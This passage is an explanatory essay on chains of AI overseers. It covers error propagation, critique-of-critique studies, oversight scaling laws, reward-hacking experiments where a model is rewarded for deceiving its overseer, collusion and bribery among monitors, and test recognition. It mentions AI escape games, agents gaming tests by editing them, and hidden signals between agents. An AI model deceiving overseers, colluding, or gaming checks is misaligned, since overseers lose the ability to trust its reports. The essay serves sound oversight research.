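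Finally, errors must not grow from one level to the next. If they stay within bounds, and each aligned agent can be used to train another, the whole stack is aligned by induction, as in a mathematical proof, but only if every step holds. If each level has a 95% chance of being sound when the one below it is sound, there is only about a 60% chance that ten levels are all sound. Leike and colleagues thought using several helpers at each level, or training them to look for one another's mistakes, might keep errors small.

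### How one error moves up

Suppose the summariser often confuses being logged in with being allowed to see a particular invoice. Of the 1,000 changes the company uses to train its reviewer, 20 lack the check that an invoice belongs to the customer asking for it. The summariser wrongly describes 15 of these as secure. It describes the other 985 changes correctly, so its overall accuracy is 98.5%.

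The engineers trust the summaries, so they reward the reviewer for accepting those 15 changes and flagging the other five. If the reviewer can't tell the two groups apart, it earns the most reward by accepting all 20. That makes it wrong about all of these bugs, up from three-quarters for the summariser.

If the summariser had misdescribed only five of the 20, the same training would have taught the reviewer to flag all 20, and the error would have disappeared. Whether an error grows can therefore depend on whether the helper is usually wrong about a particular type of case, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

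The coding agent then learns from the reviewer. Leaving out the ownership check never lowers the agent's reward, so it may start leaving the check out more often if that makes the code shorter or quicker to write.

| Agent | Effect of the error | What looks normal | Where the company could see the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Describes 15 of 20 insecure changes as secure | 98.5% overall accuracy | Comparing summaries with the code, separately for each type of bug |
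| Reviewer | Accepts all 20 | Agreement with 99.5% of the engineers' grades | Planted bugs whose labels don't depend on the summaries |
| Coding agent | Leaves out the check more often | Rising reward and few flags | Engineers testing the finished product, or customers' complaints |

The error is easiest to repair before the company trains the reviewer. After that, correcting the summariser won't correct the reviewer or the coding agent, so the company will have to retrain both.

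### Is it easier to criticise a critique?

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) stacked two overseers to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. Experts had scored a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The first overseer, the verifier, listed the flaws in each proof and gave it a score. The closer its score was to the experts', the more reward it earned, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it.

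The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the flaws the verifier reported existed and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate. The rise is weak evidence on its own, because the verifier was trained to get high marks from the same meta-verifier.

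Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. But a meta-verifier that only checks reported flaws can't find flaws the verifier missed. To look for these, they ran the verifier many times on each proof and gave the proof full marks only if none of the runs reported a legitimate flaw. This finds flaws the verifier notices occasionally, but not ones it always misses.

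*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work. Thirty-two graduates answered exam questions. Some answered alone, some criticised two other people's answers before giving their own, and some also read two critiques and criticised those. On school maths, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91%, while the time each person took stayed at around 15 minutes.

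People at the higher levels could draw on more of other people's work, so it is fairer to compare their results with a vote among critiques that took the same total effort. Across five exams, criticising the critiques beat this vote by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, or one question in 64. The experiment also doesn't isolate the difficulty of judging a critique, because participants had to answer the exam question rather than say whether a critique was sound.

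In a second experiment, AI models wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged them. People were usually more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging. But in three of four tests, adding a third level of critique lowered people's accuracy by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

When AI models did all the judging, they rarely recovered from errors made at lower levels. The table shows how often two models reached the right answer on questions they had found fairly hard.

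| Level | Gemma2 9B, both inputs wrong | Gemma2 9B, one input right | Qwen2.5 14B, both inputs wrong | Qwen2.5 14B, one input right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique of answers | 13.6% | 42.3% | 1.1% | 55.5% |
| Critique of critiques | 4.8% | 46.5% | 1.6% | 55.7% |
| Third-level critique | 2.7% | 51.1% | 1.3% | 52.3% |

The models almost always answered wrongly when both inputs were wrong, and did about as well as a coin toss between the two inputs when one was right. These models are small and old, and current ones may do much better. The company can find out by giving its auditor code with planted bugs, along with two reviews that wrongly accept the code. If the auditor catches most bugs without reviews but few when given these wrong ones, it is following the reviews.

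### Oversight as a game with ratings

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They treated each step as a game between an overseer, the *Guard*, and a usually more capable model, the *Houdini*, which tries to get past it.

Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of skill that originated in chess. If the Guard's rating in the game is G and the Houdini's is H, then

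chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent has a chance of about 9%.

The researchers also use each model's score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, as its general rating. They assume a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating, and flattens again when extra ability no longer helps. The slope of the rising part matters most. With a slope of 2, for example, a model that gains 100 general points gains 200 in the game. A model can have different slopes as a Guard and as a Houdini.

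The researchers measured these slopes in four games. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers with the best number of steps for each game would succeed if the final Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the Houdini and the Guard do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One player secretly eliminates others, while five villagers try to identify and vote out the culprit | Guard | 13.5% |
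| Debate | Two debaters argue opposite answers, and a judge picks one | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | One model hides a malicious flaw in a program, and another looks for it | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company, and a monitor tries to stop it | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others partly because a judge choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. It also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, a condition discussed in the previous section.

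The steep slope for Backdoor Code reflects programming skill more than stealth. More capable Houdinis won more often because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. Guards were no less likely to spot a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it.

### Why extra steps help and then hurt

In what Engels and colleagues call *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

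The calculation uses two gaps between the first Guard and the final Houdini. The *general gap* is the difference in their general ratings, and the *domain gap* is the difference in their ratings at the game. If both slopes are 1 and the chain has *n* equal steps, the formula becomes

chance of success = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((domain gap − general gap + general gap/*n*)/400))]^*n*.

If the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 100, a Guard working in a single step faces an opponent rated 100 points higher in the game and wins 36% of the time.

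With two steps, the first Guard oversees a model only 200 general points above it. That model's game rating as a Houdini is 200 points lower than the final model's, which puts it 100 points below the Guard. The Guard therefore wins 64% of the time. The overseen model then becomes the Guard for the final step, where it has the same 100-point advantage. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%.

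| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Smaller steps are easier, but taking more of them adds chances to fail. In this example, a Guard facing a Houdini with the same general rating would win 85% of the time. No step can do better than that, however small, so adding steps eventually makes the chain almost certain to fail.

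The best number of steps depends on who has the advantage when general ability is equal. If the Houdini has it, a single step is best in this version of the model. If the Guard has an overwhelming advantage, the best number approaches the gap in general ability × ln(10) ÷ 400, which is 2.3 for a gap of 400 and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

A developer may also have to repeat the whole process for each new system. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure means losing control permanently, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with each repetition. With a 10% risk each time, it would drop below half after seven repetitions.

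### What the calculation leaves out

The success rates for the four games are better treated as illustrations than forecasts. The tested models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so a gap of 400 lies outside the range of the experiments. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to. They also ran only single games and calculated the results for chains from those.

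The most important omission is the possibility that failures at different steps are related. Multiplying the success rates is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. In the two-step example, the chance of success is 41% if the steps are independent, 64% if they always succeed or fail together, and 28% if they never fail together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors worse or better.

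Shared failures can thus raise the odds of success in a chain where every step has to succeed, but they lower them when one overseer backs up another, as the company's auditor does for its reviewer.

Shared blind spots make it harder to know whether a step has succeeded. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass a check, and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. If a model passes three independent checks, the chance that it is dangerous is about 0.09%. If all three checks have the same blind spot, the chance is about 2.2%, or about 24 times as high, even though the developer sees the same three passes.

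*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that shared errors could mislead developers who use each generation of AI agents to assess the safety of the next. The agents may share weights, training data and a reward model, and their human reviewers may share biases. Even if no agent is sabotaging the work, ten research papers that each suggest a new model is safe could all depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

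They add that neither recursive reward modeling nor debate has a satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are correlated. Some correlations are easy to spot, such as those between two studies that use the same technique. Others may appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once. They argue this without measuring how strong such correlations are.

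### Testing each layer, and then the whole stack

Leike and colleagues recommended testing a reward model separately from the agent it trains. In an experiment they reproduced, which covered nine Atari games, the reward a model had learned from people's preferences matched the true score well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. If an agent plays badly, testing the reward model separately helps show whether the agent learned poorly or learned the wrong goal.

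But a stack of overseers can fail even if each layer tests well on its own. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that every component can pass its own test while errors build up between them. It suggests giving each stage information known to be correct, to separate the errors the stage inherits from those it introduces.

The company could do this with 100 planted bugs:

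1. Engineers count how many bugs the summariser's descriptions reveal. Suppose it is 78.
2. They write accurate summaries themselves and give these to the reviewer. Suppose it catches 90 bugs.
3. They run the two agents together.

If the reviewer relies entirely on the summaries, the stack should catch about 70% of the bugs (0.78 × 0.90). A result near 70% means most of the misses come from the summariser, so improving the reviewer would help little. A result of 85% suggests that the reviewer finds some bugs in the code even when the summary omits them. A result of 50% suggests a problem that neither separate test revealed. For instance, the summariser's wording may be misleading the reviewer, or the format the two agents use to exchange information may be dropping some of it.

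An outside judge can also inspect work two layers down. If the head of security normally reads only the auditor's reports, she could also read a sample of the code and reach her own verdict before seeing any summary or review. To test a particular claim, she can sample the work it covers. If 5% of the changes reported as secure are insecure, reading a random 60 of them gives her a 95% chance of seeing at least one insecure change. An AI system could do the reading instead, if it hasn't been trained on the summariser's or reviewer's judgements.

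There is little direct evidence on how well this works, but the reason for doing it is that an inaccurate summary from a lead agent can erase correct findings by the agents below it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. It recommends recording which agents see the original output, which see only summaries, and whether agents see one another's tentative conclusions before reaching their own. With such a record, the company could look for claims that many agents repeat but only one has checked against the code, which are the best places for an outside judge to start.

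### Comparing a flawed overseer with a better one

In a *sandwiching* experiment, researchers use a flawed overseer to train or judge a model, then compare the flawed overseer's verdicts with those of a more reliable reference overseer. The reference overseer must be able to judge the task accurately. Researchers hope that methods that make up for the flaws will also work on tasks where no such reference exists.

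A model may fail to exploit a flaw only because it didn't find it during training. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore describes experiments that reward a model for deceiving the overseer. The model, based on Llama-2 7B, played a simplified version of the word game Codenames. It had to give a clue that would lead an automatic guesser to pick as many of six good words as possible before picking one of four bad words. The true score was the number of good words guessed.

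The researchers wrote overseers with specific flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words, and a biased one underestimated how closely two of them matched the clue. In some runs, the model earned extra reward when the flawed overseer gave it a higher score than the reference did.

| How the overseer judged clues | Flaw | True score, ordinary training | True score, rewarded for deception |
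|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| With help from a critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| With help from a critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

When the negligent overseer worked alone, rewarding deception reduced the true score by more than a third. But the overseer's own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so anyone relying on it would hardly have noticed the problem.

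A critic that pointed out bad words made up for an overseer's negligence, because the overseer no longer had to search for them. But a biased overseer still misjudged the words the critic showed it. Before adding a helper, a company should therefore work out whether its overseer misses problems or finds them and misjudges them, because a helper that searches for problems only helps with the first.

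Because the game was built so that the critic would fully make up for negligence, this part of the result shows how such a mechanism works, not how well real critics perform. Each figure also comes from a single training run. A reader of the study pointed out that a critic can't win this game with a persuasive but false objection, though it might in a debate about code.

The software company could sandwich its reviewer in a similar way. The reviewer would judge changes with its usual time and tools, while senior engineers, as the reference, would spend a day on each change and test the running product. The company would compare their judgments first on ordinary changes, then on changes from a copy of the coding agent trained in an isolated environment to satisfy the reviewer but not the engineers. If the reviewer accepts 90% of both sets while the engineers' acceptance rate falls from 88%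 to 60%, the reviewer has a flaw that an agent can exploit. Telling the agent to deceive the reviewer takes less work than training it to, but is less likely to uncover flaws the agent can't already identify.

### When agents leave the checking to others

A stack can also fail because each agent does its own job and none checks the final result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies this *diffusion of responsibility*, in which agents in a team fail to prevent a harm that they would have prevented working alone.

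In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because even one that gave no unnecessary treatments would have cost about $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared the trade-off chosen by a single agent with the one chosen by a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

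The teams' programs caught far fewer sepsis cases with three of the models. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

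To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that the program would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The next table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. It also shows how much of that gain remained after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours.

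| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This fits diffusion of responsibility but isn't conclusive. The model reading the transcripts had access to each program's outcome, so it may have searched the bad runs more closely for neglect, even though it had to support its findings with quotations. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

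Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, whether they were separate agents, the programmers themselves or the manager, even when the researchers told them to consider the safety of the whole system. The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. The safety document listed the system's safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. It seemed to make the agents more cautious without making them test more. Using both the safety lead and the safety document was the most reliable arrangement on both programming tasks, though on the recommender it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. A similar combination worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other developers' models may respond differently.

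The software company can look for the same problem by counting in its logs how often any agent runs the complete product, how often one reports a harm, and how often someone then fixes it. If agents run the complete product less often after the company adds another reviewer, the product may have become less safe even if each reviewer's hit rate is unchanged.

Planted cases can also test this if the bug appears only when two acceptable changes are combined. One change might move the invoice ownership check into a shared service, while another lets a page fetch invoices without using that service. Either could be safe alone, so reviewers who judge them separately may accept both. If nobody catches the combination, the company can give one agent responsibility for the whole product and the authority to fix it, then plant similar pairs to see whether that agent finds them. The company should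 also retest the other reviewers, because they may check less once another agent is in charge of safety.

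## Where the chain of overseers can end

An agent in charge of safety is one more overseer that somebody has to check. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this the problem of *infinite monitoring chains*. As an argument against every arrangement of overseers, it has two premises:

1. Every overseer may fail.
2. Only another overseer can discover that an overseer has failed.

Any finite chain has a last overseer. The first premise implies that this overseer may fail, and the second implies that nobody would discover the failure, so no finite chain is secure.

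The worry is much older than AI. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) traced it to the Roman author Juvenal, who thought it pointless to put wives under guard because husbands couldn't trust the guards either. About five centuries earlier, Plato had thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight, in effect rejecting the first premise, at least for guardians of the right kind.

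### Certainty and low probability

The first premise is true of every AI system and every person, but "may fail" describes an overseer that misses one bug in a million as well as one that misses one in ten. The argument therefore shows that oversight can't offer certainty, which no safety measure does, but it doesn't show how low the probability of failure can go.

Suppose the software company passes every change through several overseers in turn, and each misses 10% of serious bugs. The second column of the table assumes that the overseers' errors are independent. The third assumes that 2% of bugs are of a kind that no overseer can detect.

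| Number of overseers | Bugs all of them miss, independent errors | Bugs all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

A short chain of overseers is enough for most purposes if their errors are independent. When they share the blind spot, the third and fourth overseers add almost nothing, and later ones would add even less. A different kind of check could still help, so the choice of the last layer matters more than the number of layers below it. For example, if outside security engineers found half the bugs that got past the AI overseers, the miss rate would fall to about 1%.

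The second premise is false as it stands. A customer who sees somebody else's invoice discovers that the reviewer failed, without overseeing anything. Corrada-Emmanuel also points out that judging gets simpler further up the chain. An AI system may write a long essay, but a judge comparing two essays only has to choose the first, the second or a tie. This makes the judge's answers easier to count and compare, but not necessarily easier to get right, since a one-word verdict on a large program can take days of work.

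### Contradictions and checkable facts

Contradictions between overseers can also reveal a failure without another overseer, as with the alarms that work without the correct answers, but complete agreement doesn't show that any of the overseers is right.

Corrada-Emmanuel would apply the same logic to the experts who write answer keys. He proposes that when experts disagree, whoever publishes their key should report the highest accuracy they could all have had, given how often they disagreed. An owner could then judge how far to trust the key.

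A test result is a more reliable place to end the chain than another overseer's opinion. For example, the company can log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice. If the invoice appears, the access check is missing, whatever the reviewer and auditor concluded. If it doesn't appear, the result covers only that page and those two accounts. Tests are also less reliable when the coding agent can edit them, because it can make them pass without fixing the code.

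A machine-checked proof can cover every input. A program called a proof checker verifies each step by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether the proof's author was honest or competent. The company still has to trust the checker, but the checker is a comparatively small program that many people can inspect, and it stays the same from one proof to the next.

Deciding what to prove is the harder part. Suppose a proof shows that the program releases an invoice only when the customer's number matches the number on the invoice. One customer could still see another's invoice if the company has given both the same number, or if a support page outside the program also displays invoices. Tests and proofs replace thousands of judgements about code with a few judgements about what the code should do. People still have to make those few, though they can review them as often as they like. Much of what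 overseers judge, such as whether a research plan is sensible, has no test or proof.

### Making honest oversight pay

Economists have looked for rewards that give an overseer a reason to do the job well. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked in 1972 how a firm could stop members of a team from shirking when no one can tell from the team's output who did what. The firm can hire a monitor, but the monitor may shirk too. They proposed letting the monitor keep whatever is left after paying the workers, so that careless monitoring costs the monitor money.

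Rahman's working paper *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) found a flaw in this answer. If the monitor pays the workers and their pay depends on the monitor's report, the monitor gains by reporting that they shirked. A software vendor would have the same incentive if its AI reviewer decided how much of a shared budget went to the coding agent's vendor.

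Rahman introduces his own solution with the example of a restaurant, where Ann hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he can't be sure of his wage unless he counts.

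The same idea works when the monitor watches a person. In Rahman's main example, Friday works and Robinson monitors him, and each task takes one unit of effort. If Robinson doesn't monitor, he learns nothing about what Friday did. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally asks him, in secret, to shirk. Robinson gets paid only if his report matches what the owner asked Friday to do.

If the owner asks Friday to work nine times in ten, then under Rahman's formula Robinson earns 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting shirking.

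| What Robinson does | Pay when the owner asked for work (90%) | Pay when the owner asked for shirking (10%) | Average pay | Average pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports honestly | 1.11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Rests and always reports work | 1.11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

At these rates Robinson is indifferent between monitoring honestly and resting. If the owner raises both payments by a tenth, monitoring earns him 1.2 after effort and resting earns 1.1. The requests to shirk are essential because if Friday always worked, Robinson would know the right report without looking. He would then stop looking, and Friday could shirk.

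Rahman also addressed the regress, proving that an owner can come as close as desired to the behaviour they want if each way of departing from it could show up in some occasional check. The monitor may harmlessly depart from the instructions for that check in ways nobody can detect. If Robinson is the monitor and finds a lazier method that produces the same reports with the same probabilities whatever Friday does, he is still monitoring Friday. If the lazier method changes the reports in some situation, the owner can create that situation and make the method unprofitable. Because the number of possible actions is finite, the search for undetectable shortcuts has to stop, and at that point nobody has to watch the monitor.

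The contract in effect pays an overseer according to its results on planted cases. Whether this would discipline an AI overseer depends on assumptions that are easier to meet with a restaurant till.

| What the contract assumes | Whether an AI overseer meets it |
|---|---|
| The owner knows the right report | Yes, for planted bugs that engineers have confirmed |
| The monitor wants the payment | Partly. Rewards shape a model during training, but a model in use normally receives none |
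| The monitor can't tell which departures the owner requested | Doubtful, since models are getting better at recognising tests |
| The worker doesn't tell the monitor about the request | Doubtful if the two agents can exchange messages or hidden signals |
| The owner can request anything the worker might do | No. A coding agent may hide a bug of a kind that no engineer thought to plant |
| Payments can be as large as necessary | No. If Robinson checks Friday once in a hundred times, Friday's pay for confirmed work must be 100 times the cost of his effort |

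The second assumption holds better for the company that sells the overseer. A vendor paid according to its reviewer's results on secretly planted bugs has a reason to build a good reviewer, but also a reason to build one that recognises when a bug has been planted.

Rahman admits that the contract doesn't prevent collusion, because Robinson and Friday could both avoid effort if Friday told Robinson what the owner had asked for. He found a variant of the payments that gives Friday no reason to volunteer this information, but he found nothing that stops Robinson from buying it.

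### Circles and bribes

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) describes Hurwicz's suggestion to bend the chain into a circle, in which B monitors A, C monitors how B does so, and A monitors C. At the software company, the reviewer would check the coding agent, the auditor would check the reviewer, and the coding agent would check the auditor, so no overseer would be last.

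Strulovici objects that each member of a circle of overseers has some control over its own monitor. The coding agent could go easy on the auditor, which could go easy on the reviewer, which could go easy on the coding agent. The colluding pairs in Cahyono's game were circles of two. A circle also does nothing about errors that its members share.

A straight chain may not be safe from collusion either. In Strulovici's model, one agent decides whether to commit a crime, and a second decides whether to make the effort to investigate. If the second accuses the first, a third decides whether to investigate that accusation, and so on. Anyone who discovers wrongdoing can offer to keep quiet in return for a bribe. Investigations sometimes miss real wrongdoing.

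To prevent bribery, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the punishment that person would pay to avoid. But a large reward tempts the investigator to make accusations without investigating. Deterring this requires a large punishment for false accusations, so the next investigator needs a reward large enough to turn down a bribe from the first. The rewards therefore have to grow from layer to layer.

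Suppose investigations succeed half the time and no reward can exceed ten times the cost of an investigation. Under Strulovici's formula, the required reward then grows by at least 5% per layer and would pass the limit within about 45 layers. An agent at that point has no reason to investigate honestly, so the agent before it risks nothing by making a false accusation, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first investigator. Strulovici concludes that when rewards and punishments are bounded, the answer to who will guard the guardians is "no one".

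This is the most rigorous form of the regress argument, but it can fail if its assumptions don't hold. It assumes that the guardians have no ethical motives, and Strulovici takes the result as evidence of how much institutions depend on people who do. Developers try to train models to be honest whatever the reward, and the argument would fail if an overseer had that disposition. The owner would still need evidence that the training had worked. The argument also assumes that neighbouring overseers can strike deals, which an owner can make harder by keeping them from communicating.

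The proof also assumes that investigations can fail. If they always exposed false accusations, the rewards would no longer have to grow. A machine-checked proof or a decisive test is nearly that reliable, so even one layer that ends in a checkable fact can remove the need for growing rewards, which a long series of mutually suspicious overseers can't do.

### A person at the top

Most companies would end the chain with a person. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues published results that seemed to support this. People who talked to an imperfect language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model did alone.

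Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If the benefit had come from cross-examining the model, people who sent more messages should have been right more often. The researchers suggest that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

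The reanalysis is inconclusive, because people probably asked more about the harder questions and got more of those wrong. It also found no such pattern in a second task, reading comprehension. But the suggested strategy would make a poor last layer of oversight, because it works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and gives them no way to recognise the model's mistakes on anything else.

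Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer the questions unaided. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from a chatbot that got exactly three of them right. Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. If they had accepted all its answers, they would have scored 75%.

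The chatbot was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and people got 72 of those right, a hit rate of 37.5% as overseers. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the chatbot's correct answers. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had been wrong beforehand but gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 of the 72, or about a fifth of all the chatbot's errors, people caught it in contradictions or worked out the answer from what they learned by questioning it.

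Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. That comparison wasn't planned in advance, so the result is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, asked each of them 48 questions and had them spend about 20 minutes researching each answer online. The freelancers first saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Those who also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to research scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help.

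As mentioned earlier, both groups became more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. People seem to have counted each true detail they confirmed as evidence for the conclusion, even when the error was elsewhere. An engineer who confirms nine of a reviewer's ten remarks about a change could easily make the same mistake and take them as evidence for the tenth.

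Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answers may have moved the scores in the main experiment towards the model's own, lowering those of the best researchers and raising those of the worst. This is only weak evidence, because the group had ten people and wasn't randomly assigned. It suggests that a company should test the people it puts at the top, as it would test any overseer, and have them reach a verdict before they see the AI's.

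Hiding the verdict may not be enough because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, people can often guess what a model would claim. Somebody asked to judge whether a capable model is telling the truth about its own aims already knows what the model says, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is right about so much else. The published version of the study adds that these results provide little evidence about how promising more elaborate methods are. The participants also weren't specialists, whereas a software company would use senior engineers. Still, neither experiment supports treating a person's approval as the correct verdict.

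### Anchors that share the judges' errors

A person who has seen and believed the AI's answer may repeat its errors. If the company then uses that person's verdicts as the standard for checking the overseers, the overseers will look better than they are.

Statistical methods for measuring the error that a panel of judges shares usually assume that the anchor is free of that error. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, September 2026) examines what happens when the anchor contains some of it, starting from the same model of judges' scores as Afrin and Shihab.

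Let T be the variance of true quality and C the variance of the shared error. Let B1 and B2 be the covariances of two anchors with the shared error, so that a clean anchor has a B of 0. The owner can calculate four quantities from the scores:

- K, the covariance between two judges, which equals T + C
- M1, the covariance between the judges and the first anchor, which equals T + B1
- M2, the same for the second anchor, which equals T + B2
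- P, the covariance between the anchors, which equals T + B1·B2/C.

Solving these equations gives

T = (K·P − M1·M2) ÷ (K + P − M1 − M2),

and the other unknowns follow by subtraction.

Suppose T is 1, C is 0.8, and both anchors are equally contaminated, with B1 and B2 at 0.4. Then K is 1.8, M1 and M2 are 1.4, and P is 1.2. The formula gives (2.16 − 1.96) ÷ (3.0 − 2.8), or 1, which is correct. An owner who assumed that the first anchor was clean would take M1, 1.4, as the variance of true quality and estimate the shared error at 0.4, half its real size. The owner would also calculate B2 as 0, so the second anchor would appear clean and seem to confirm the first, because both have the same bias.

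Sunkavalli measures contamination as the correlation between an anchor's error and the judges' shared error. In simulations where the second anchor's true contamination was 0.5, the method that relies on the first anchor being clean estimated that value correctly when the first anchor was clean. Its estimate fell to 0.41, 0.27 and 0.00 as the first anchor's contamination rose to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The new formula's estimate stayed at 0.50 throughout.

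The formula works only if the scores really have this structure, which nobody can verify directly. If they do, however, every pair of judges should have the same covariance, and this can be tested. Sunkavalli uses this as a preliminary test and reports that both real panels he tried failed it. One panel was three people who had rated 431 stories, and the other was six AI judges from different providers that had scored 499 answers to maths and science questions.

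For the AI panel, he constructed three anchors with known contamination of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The panel failed the preliminary test, and applying the formula anyway gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The first makes the clean anchor look almost completely contaminated, and the last is impossible for a correlation. Adjusting each judge's scores using the correct answers brought the estimates down to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, but an owner who had the correct answers wouldn't need the method. Even the adjusted scores failed the preliminary test. No real panel has yet passed it, so the evidence for the formula still comes only from simulated judges.

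Passing the test wouldn't guarantee a reliable estimate either. A prompt template shared by all the judges may give them a common error that the test can't detect and that usually makes contaminated anchors look cleaner. Sunkavalli advises against using the formula on such a panel, which rules out many of the panels companies run. The formula also needs scores on a continuous scale. If the judges and anchors all give ratings from one to five, no number of anchors is enough to measure contamination, and accept-or-flag verdicts are even coarser.

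No such calculation can detect an error that affects every judge and every anchor equally, because the error looks exactly like quality. Only this part of the regress argument still holds. Statistics can compare the sources of verdicts with one another, but the owner needs to know how each source was made to have reason to think they don't all share an error.

The company should therefore choose anchors that are unlikely to fail together, such as attempts to break into the running product, confirmed customer incidents and verdicts from engineers who haven't seen the reviewer's verdict. It should record who made each label, what they had read beforehand and whether an AI system drafted it.

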